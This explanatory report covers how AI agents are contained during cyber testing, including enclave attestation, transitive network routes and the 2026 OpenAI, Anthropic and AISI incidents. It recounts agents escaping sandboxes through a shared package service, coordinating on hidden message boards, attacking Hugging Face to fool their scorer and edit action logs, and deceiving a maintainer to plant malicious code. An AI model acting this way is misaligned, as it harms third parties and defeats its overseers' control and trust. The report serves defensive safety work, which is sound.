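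Suppose a developer and a testing institute agree to run a cyber test in an enclave. They prepare an image that contains the harness, a container for the agent and a custom Docker configuration, which mistakenly omits the setting that switches the network off. Both parties approve the image, and its hash becomes the agreed value. On the day of the test, the hash matches and the signature is valid, so the developer releases the weights, and the agent connects to the internet.

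Every step of the attestation worked and correctly identified the software that ran, but that software was unsafe. Even with a correct configuration, an agent might exploit a flaw after the enclave has started, and the initial measurement would stay the same. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that attestation proves neither that an agent is honest nor that the measured software remains uncompromised.

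The result is harder to interpret if the hash leaves something out. For example, the initial measurement does not cover network rules that the harness loads from a separate file after start-up. Arm's design allows software to add later measurements, but someone has to set this up. A firewall on another machine needs separate evidence. Attestation would still help after the escape, since investigators could find which setting was missing from the exact image that ran and identify every other test that used that image.

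Putting an agent in an enclave can weaken containment. Guillotine's supervisor relies on reading the model's memory, and an enclave prevents the host from doing that. A monitor inside the same enclave could read the memory, but an agent that took over the enclave's kernel could disable the monitor.

Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, try to serve both aims with two confidential virtual machines. The agent runs in one and its supervisor in the other, and the host can read neither. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk, so it sends every file and network request through memory shared only with the supervisor's machine, which applies the rules. The agent holds fake passwords, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in approved requests, so an agent that found another way onto the network would have no working credentials.

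This resembles Guillotine's shared memory and interrupts, but it uses enclaves instead of separate cores. Abdollahi and colleagues built a working prototype, which transferred data at a rate 51 to 70 per cent lower than when the agent and supervisor shared one virtual machine. These figures are approximate because no commercial chip had the Arm features they needed, so they emulated the processor's protections in software. The supervisor can monitor the agent's requests but not all its computations. Some covert channels to the host remain, and the design does not protect against physical attacks.

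### Physical attacks on enclaves

When Schnabl and colleagues presented their protocol in mid-2025, they expected memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine. That October, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that it does not do so on recent Intel and AMD server chips. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they extracted the keys that Intel machines use to prove their attestations are genuine. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for any software, including software running outside an enclave. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work without any enclave protection, and extracted secret keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine.

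In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its products. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan to provide mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded similarly to two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Their position is consistent with what they had promised, but Chuang and colleagues found many services that used enclaves specifically to avoid trusting whoever ran the machine.

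A software update will not fix the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that chip makers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

In AI testing, the value of attestation depends on who holds the machine. If a developer runs an audit on its own servers and the auditor relies on attestation to detect cheating, the attestation adds little to the developer's word, because the developer has all the access that the attack requires. If a company that both parties trust runs the machine in a guarded data centre, attestation still offers useful protection against remote intruders and substituted software. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check where a chip is, or accept only particular chips known to be in secure places. Running the same audit on enclaves from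 several makers would make a result harder to forge, but Schnabl and colleagues note that a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

Physical attacks matter less for containing an agent, because it cannot handle equipment unless it persuades a person to help. Mickens and colleagues planned for that possibility with tamper-evident hardware and regular human inspections.

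A guarded building does not protect against every attack on attestation, because some can be carried out entirely in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a secret underlying the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan server chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists stronger hardware, a tamper-resistant module that can run a model but not release its weights, among the projects that still need developing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to raise them with chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

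## Permitted connections that become routes out

Containers, virtual machines and hardware boundaries limit what an agent can do to the machine it runs on. A tester must also decide which other machines the agent may contact, and a permitted connection can lead further than the tester intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared service with internet access to reach the internet from sandboxes that had no direct connection to it.

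### Direct and transitive access

A sandbox has direct access to a system if it may open a connection to that system. Transitive access means reaching a forbidden system by way of a permitted one. In the smallest case, the sandbox may contact a service, A, and A may contact the internet:

sandbox → A → internet

No rule allows the sandbox to contact the internet, but an agent that takes control of A can do whatever A can do, including sending requests to any website. The agent may not need full control. A might forward requests as part of its normal work, or a flaw might let the agent choose where A sends them. To find everything an agent might reach, a tester has to follow every chain of arrows that starts at the sandbox. Once a chain reaches the internet, it can continue through any badly protected server there.

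The same kind of diagram applies to keeping runs apart:

run 1 → A ← run 2

The two runs have no direct connection to each other, but they can communicate through A if it stores something that run 1 wrote and shows it to run 2, even if A has no internet connection.

Testers usually control connections with an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. Even a short allowlist may still let an agent reach other destinations through the listed services, so the tester has to check what each service can do, both in normal use and under an agent's control. The services below might all appear on the allowlist for a cyber test.

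| Permitted service | Why the test needs it | What an agent might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed archive of software, with no network of its own | Installing tools | The contents of the archive |
| Software service that downloads missing items | Installing tools | The internet |
| File store shared by all runs | Saving results | Other runs' files and a place to leave messages |
| Cloud management service | Starting a second machine | New machines and new network routes |

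The first two services do the same job for the test, but only the second has an onward connection to the internet.

### Why OpenAI's sandboxes had a package service

Agents working on programming or hacking tasks often need to install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries on the internet. OpenAI did not want its research containers to contact the registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product, which downloaded packages from the registries and stored them for the containers. Some workloads could also view web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

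According to OpenAI, this arrangement reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. It was a sensible way to avoid giving every container its own connection to the registries, but it also meant that many containers shared one complex service that needed internet access.

OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first public account of the incident, and added a week later that the models had no direct internet access. These statements could both be true even if the models could reach the internet indirectly, through another system they were allowed to connect to.

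### The signs in May and June

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get the files through Artifactory, but wrote a file to the service in the process. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board.

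By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, other agents went through the web cache to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and created files there using access tokens that its users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. One of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access around this time, but the leaders handling the security response in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

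*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. It says OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, which could use the notes earlier models had left. The open route therefore affected the model's training as well as its later tests. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings or using improvised channels, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

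Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. An alert the next day led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but the responders let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw and brought a fresh copy online on 6 July. Switching to the fresh copy also erased the agents' message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

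### From 8 to 21 July

Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. OpenAI had blocked the flaw it knew about but kept the connection, and the agents found other flaws. The dates below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory and start new message boards there |
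| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal credentials from Hugging Face, then run their own commands on its servers |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines |
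| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, and agents regain administrator access to OpenAI's Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, which are taking over one of its research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |
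| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which those controls had to let it contact. Stronger container isolation alone would not have closed this route. Of the changes OpenAI made on 20 July, the block on outbound traffic, not the move to microVMs, cut the connection.

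The full chain was much longer than the two arrows in the first diagram:

sandbox → Artifactory → internet → application on Modal → Hugging Face

The agents broke into the customer's application but not Modal's own platform. They then ran commands and sent requests from the application. They also used an already exposed credential to store files in an account on another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

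Hugging Face's records contain about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's timeline, based on those records, puts the start of the attack on 9 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Fortune's timeline probably starts earlier because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release. These agents carried out the main attack. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but ran in these tests without its usual classifiers. They repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private data.

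### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. When OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, it asked only about its own data.

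Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual use of accounts connected to Artifactory. The alert was triggered by an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with Organization 1, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack on its own systems. It had also seen in its records the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same Organization 1 account.

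OpenAI therefore learned only about a week after the attack ended that its agents had attacked another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this as a failure of monitoring. The discovery also depended on luck, because the alert came from separate activity that continued after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to link them to the attack.

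### How separate runs began to work together

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

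OpenAI intended each run to be isolated, but the runs shared Artifactory, which did not separate its users' activity. An agent could see which packages other agents had requested, and this revealed that others were working alongside it before any of them had left a message. Until July, many runs also shared a credential, so the service could not use it to tell those runs apart.

Agents needed flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, but they could have passed messages between runs even if it had been fully patched. In May, they left messages using the shared credential and ordinary features of the service. After OpenAI removed that credential, they found another way to leave messages that needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

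This changed what the agents could achieve. As an illustration, suppose an attack depends on three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. The chance that one agent makes all three is one in a million. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is

1 − (1 − 0.01³)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1 per cent. If the agents share everything they learn, different agents can make the three discoveries, and the chance becomes

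(1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.99998

This simple model assumes independent discoveries and perfect sharing, but the real agents sometimes ignored one another or got in each other's way. Still, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. One agent with little time left passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later assigned work to hundreds of agents.

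Sharing also spread the attack quickly. After one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds switched to the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them, and they found errors in its work. The message count comes from the stored board, so it is probably more reliable than the figures that required a model to classify what each agent was doing.

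Separation also has to continue after a run ends. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. A fresh container for each run does not prevent this if the service outside the container keeps old files.

### The link with unsolvable tasks

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had:

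(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into using the weakness the agent is told to use. An agent on such a task has no legitimate way to succeed, and these agents rarely gave up. Agents on hard tasks also tended to work longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did, so the 47-fold difference may partly reflect longer runs.

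The events in May suggest that impossible tasks matter even outside hacking tests. The agents that started the first message board were missing files they needed for ordinary work, a spreadsheet in one case and a protein database in another.

Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face have changed. OpenAI at first said they were looking for the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's similar view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers within hours of starting the main board. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Some also worked on altering the records of their own actions. An agent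 could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

Someone designing an allowlist around the needs of the tasks would not have anticipated that the agents would go to Hugging Face. The tasks did not require it, and the agents went there because of a false belief about the scorer. A tester cannot safely leave a route open because they expect an agent to have no reason to use it.

### The rules OpenAI adopted

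According to OpenAI's technical report, the lack of direct internet access was not enough because workloads could reach and exploit shared services. OpenAI's new rules require technical controls that deny high-risk or untrusted workloads both direct and transitive internet access. These workloads can get internet material only through a cached service, and only when a particular workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the service to fetch live pages if approved case by case.

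The workload must also have no control over the boundary. On 19 July, agents that had gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster created load balancers, which direct network traffic to servers, in the company's public cloud. This potentially exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. A firewall around the original sandbox does not block connections through a new entrance that an agent creates elsewhere, so OpenAI's new controls also cover compromised services.

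OpenAI now treats supporting services as part of the boundary, and it removed Artifactory from the research platform entirely. A package service that can contact the internet is part of the trusted computing base, because the sandbox's isolation from the internet depends on it. If several runs share the service, their isolation from each other depends on it too. Engineers who examine only the container will miss both dependencies.

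These rules depend on OpenAI correctly identifying high-risk work. The trouble in May began with training tasks that few people would have called high-risk. OpenAI partly addresses this by applying its strictest safeguards to all workloads that use its Astra models, as well as to all cyber-related work. Judging risk by the model makes sense, because a capable agent still has its hacking skills when it is working on a spreadsheet.

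OpenAI argues that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, replies that the design was at fault because every supposedly isolated agent could reach one component with network access. The agents' ability to find new flaws was remarkable, but the evidence favours Horatau on the design. Nobody needed to know about a particular flaw to see the path from the sandbox to Artifactory and on to the internet, and agents had already used that path in May.

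Better-behaved models would reduce the number of agents that try such a route. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its coding product cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. But even with the same reduction, about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have remained, and one can be enough to find a way through. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes one that recognised the attack as unauthorised and paused, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, the Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine argues that boundaries must therefore be in the infrastructure, where an agent's reasoning cannot override them.

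### Packages and web pages without a live connection

The main objection to closing every route is that realistic tests need outside material. Which package an agent needs may not be clear until halfway through a task. If the agent cannot install it, it may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, and the tester will underestimate what it can do.

Cutting off access can also make an agent more likely to probe the boundary. The spreadsheet task of 8 May became impossible because the agent could not reach Google Drive. A tester who removes internet access should check that each task can still be completed inside the sandbox. This check would have caught the missing spreadsheet and protein files, but it would not have fixed the ExploitGym tasks whose stated weakness could never be exploited, because no package could make them solvable.

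Testers can supply outside material in several ways:

| Arrangement | Connection to the internet during the test | What the test loses | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that fetches live pages or packages | Yes | Very little | Agents can misuse or take over the service |
| Cache that fetches only missing items | Yes | Very little | The same, because the connection still exists |
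| Offline copy shared by all runs | No | Anything nobody thought to include | Runs may communicate through it |
| Separate offline copy for each run | No | The same, plus storage and preparation time | Harmful or compromised material already in the copy |

A cache that contacts the internet for missing items is a live connection, even if it answers nearly every request from storage. Each outgoing request can also carry information, because whoever receives it can read the requested address. OpenAI's old web cache had central controls, but agents still used it in May to create files on Hugging Face. The cached service in the new rules will keep high-risk workloads off the internet only if it cannot fetch anything from the internet on their behalf.

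For most cyber tests, an offline copy seems worth the inconvenience. The tester usually knows the target software in advance and can load common tools along with it. If agents ask for other packages, the tester can record the requests, check the packages, add them and repeat the affected runs. An offline copy would work poorly for testing how well an agent researches current events, but such a test rarely requires switching off the agent's safeguards or giving it hacking tools.

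Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos goes further, saying in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet. OpenAI could do this with its own models, but an outside tester would need the model weights.

It is hard to separate how much stricter isolation disrupts training from the effects of OpenAI's other changes. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. But OpenAI was also responding to evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how much offline packages alone would disrupt training.

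An offline copy of the packages must still keep runs separate. If agents can write to a shared copy, they can leave messages in it. Making the copy read-only prevents this, but the service must also hide which packages other runs have requested, because OpenAI's agents first noticed one another through that information.

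## Deciding and checking whether a test can reach the internet

Offline packages keep an agent off the internet only if every other route is also closed, and testers can be wrong about whether it is. The access they intend may differ from the access the network allows, so there are three states to distinguish.

| State | What the testers intend | What the network allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | No internet access | No route to the internet, direct or transitive |
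| Open by decision | Internet access | The access they granted, sometimes with limits |
| Open by mistake | No internet access | A route that the testers do not know about or think harmless |

A sealed test can still use a remote model through the harness. By this definition, OpenAI's sandboxes were open by mistake in July, although its agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet. The reverse mistake is to run a test without the internet access it needs. This harms no outsider but can make a task impossible, as it did with OpenAI's spreadsheet task.

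A test that can reach the internet by mistake is the hardest to recognise, because an extra connection doesn't cause the errors that would lead someone to investigate a missing one. Commands run and scores come back as usual, so the testers have no reason to look for outgoing traffic that they believe is impossible. An alarm for break-outs may not go off either, because the agent can reach the internet without breaking out.

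The agent may also have trouble noticing that it has reached the real internet. Cyber tests often include imitation companies with realistic websites, so a real company can look like part of the exercise. If the testers have told the agent that it has no internet access, it has reason to assume that any real site it finds is fake.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online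 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Neither company knew this until Anthropic's search, about three months after the earliest of the six runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

The search covered tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and used an AI agent to find them. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the agent had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

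A list of tests that might have been online can easily leave out one that was online by mistake. Anthropic's next search avoided this problem by looking in the transcripts for traces of the internet, such as public network addresses. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, though with so many transcripts the company had to trust Claude's judgement of what was serious.

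| Model | Runs | Complication in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Copied the real company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account |
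| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise mentioned a real public software registry | Published a malicious package there, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

The models misread their situation in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The research model ran experiments to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

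Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run in isolation. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the network was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, compared with 11 per cent without the added signs. But it still went on to act outside the exercise about as often as it did without them.

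In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it attributed their behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. A tester therefore cannot count on an agent to notice an open connection and stop. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

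Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for verifying that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but this work did not cover evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. When Anthropic checked its own sandboxes after the incidents, it also found misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising any outside system.

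Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access as well. Two developers that use the same testing company share a layer of isolation, so one error there can expose both.

Most of what outsiders know about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of the congressman's questions. A week later, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and announced that METR would investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

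### Internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its test access to the internet. Its agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents used the connection against real people and organisations.

The test compared an existing practice network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5.

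| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about 21 per cent of its runs. The zero for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. If they did the same in 5 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no case in 44 would still be

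0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents on the same task to collaborate. Later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts, so internet access linked runs that were supposed to be independent.

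AISI provided the connection so that agents could fetch tools, but it also let them open accounts, post and send messages. An allowlist would have only partly solved this, because GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, is also a common source of tools.

AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The error cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

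An alert revealed the problem on 28 July, after data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. When testers allow internet access, they expect to see web traffic, so they investigate only when something more unusual happens.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it could resume most of its work. Staff now have to justify open internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber tests.

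Live internet access has also caused problems for Anthropic outside hacking exercises. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

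The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The company considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, and at least one came from a researcher's ordinary use of Claude, not from a test. But the government form case shows that when a test combines imitation pages with live access, an agent can carry on with the real page if the imitation fails. In a sealed test, it would get an error.

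Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public tests and moved others offline.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

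On 31 August, Anthropic published practices that it had asked outside testers to commit to. They cover every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. By default, a cyber test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

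Four of the practices bear directly on the seal, and each has limits.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the seal before every evaluation | Nobody knew that machines at Irregular were online | The check may miss a route, or a route may open later |
| Keep API keys outside the sandbox | An agent that controls the sandbox could take the key | The program that holds the key may have flaws |
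| Check that each task is solvable | Agents look elsewhere when they cannot solve the task | The target may fail during the run |
| State limits as instructions | A false claim about the network misleads the agent | The agent may ignore an instruction from much earlier |

The simplest way to check whether a test is sealed off from the internet is to try to contact an outside server that the tester controls. If the attempt succeeds, the test is open, but a failure rules out only the route the tester tried. The tester also has to repeat the attempt from every machine the agent might take over. In Opus 4.7's test, the agent's own container had direct internet access. The internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 got out through the target machines, so a check from the agent's container alone might have found nothing wrong in those two tests.

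Anthropic therefore also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, and it is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

A short trial is a poor guide to a large evaluation. Suppose a flaw gives the agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out per attempt. Ten trial attempts would reveal the flaw only about 1 per cent of the time:

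1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

An evaluation of 1,000 runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. An agent that is trying to escape should succeed more often than one working on an ordinary task, so the trial is somewhat more informative than this calculation implies. Anthropic still recommends testing at length before an evaluation begins.

An API key is a secret code that gives access to the model. An agent that could read the key could use it outside the test, or pass it to someone else, to run a model with reduced safeguards. A program outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to each request, so the agent never sees it.

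Testers check that tasks are solvable because several incidents began after an agent got stuck on its assigned task. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had first made no progress against its intended target. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its target before it turned to the real company. AISI describes another cyber test, in which a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

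A check before the run would not have prevented every such case. The research model's target stopped working when its 24-hour limit ran out, and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so testers need to keep checking the target during a run.

It also helps to give the agent a way to stop. Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to give up if the environment had failed, the model gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

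Anthropic distinguishes between telling an agent "You do not have internet access", which is a claim, and "You should not access the internet", which is an instruction. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident support this reasoning. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and adding a registration record showing that the company was an established business made almost no difference, with a rate of 67 per cent. Telling the model that it had no permission had a much larger effect. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from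 the operator reduced it to zero.

However, an instruction may not hold for a whole run. A reminder of the permitted targets made Mythos 5 stop in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so most of them came long after the opening prompt. But these replays began when the model was already close to harmful actions. An instruction at the start might keep an agent from adopting a harmful plan at all, which the replays could not test.

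### What sealing costs the measurement

An agent in a sealed test may fail only because it lacks a tool, which may lead the developer to design safeguards for a less capable model than the one it has. AISI gave realism as a reason for allowing open internet access, but its incident report does not estimate how far scores would fall without that access. Open access can instead make scores too high, because an agent may find a published solution, so the higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

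Blocking internet access restricts tests more when they need more than a predictable set of tools. AISI explains that many of its evaluations require services outside its control, for example when it studies how agents respond to hostile material on the web. A fixed copy of a few pages is a limited substitute for the live web.

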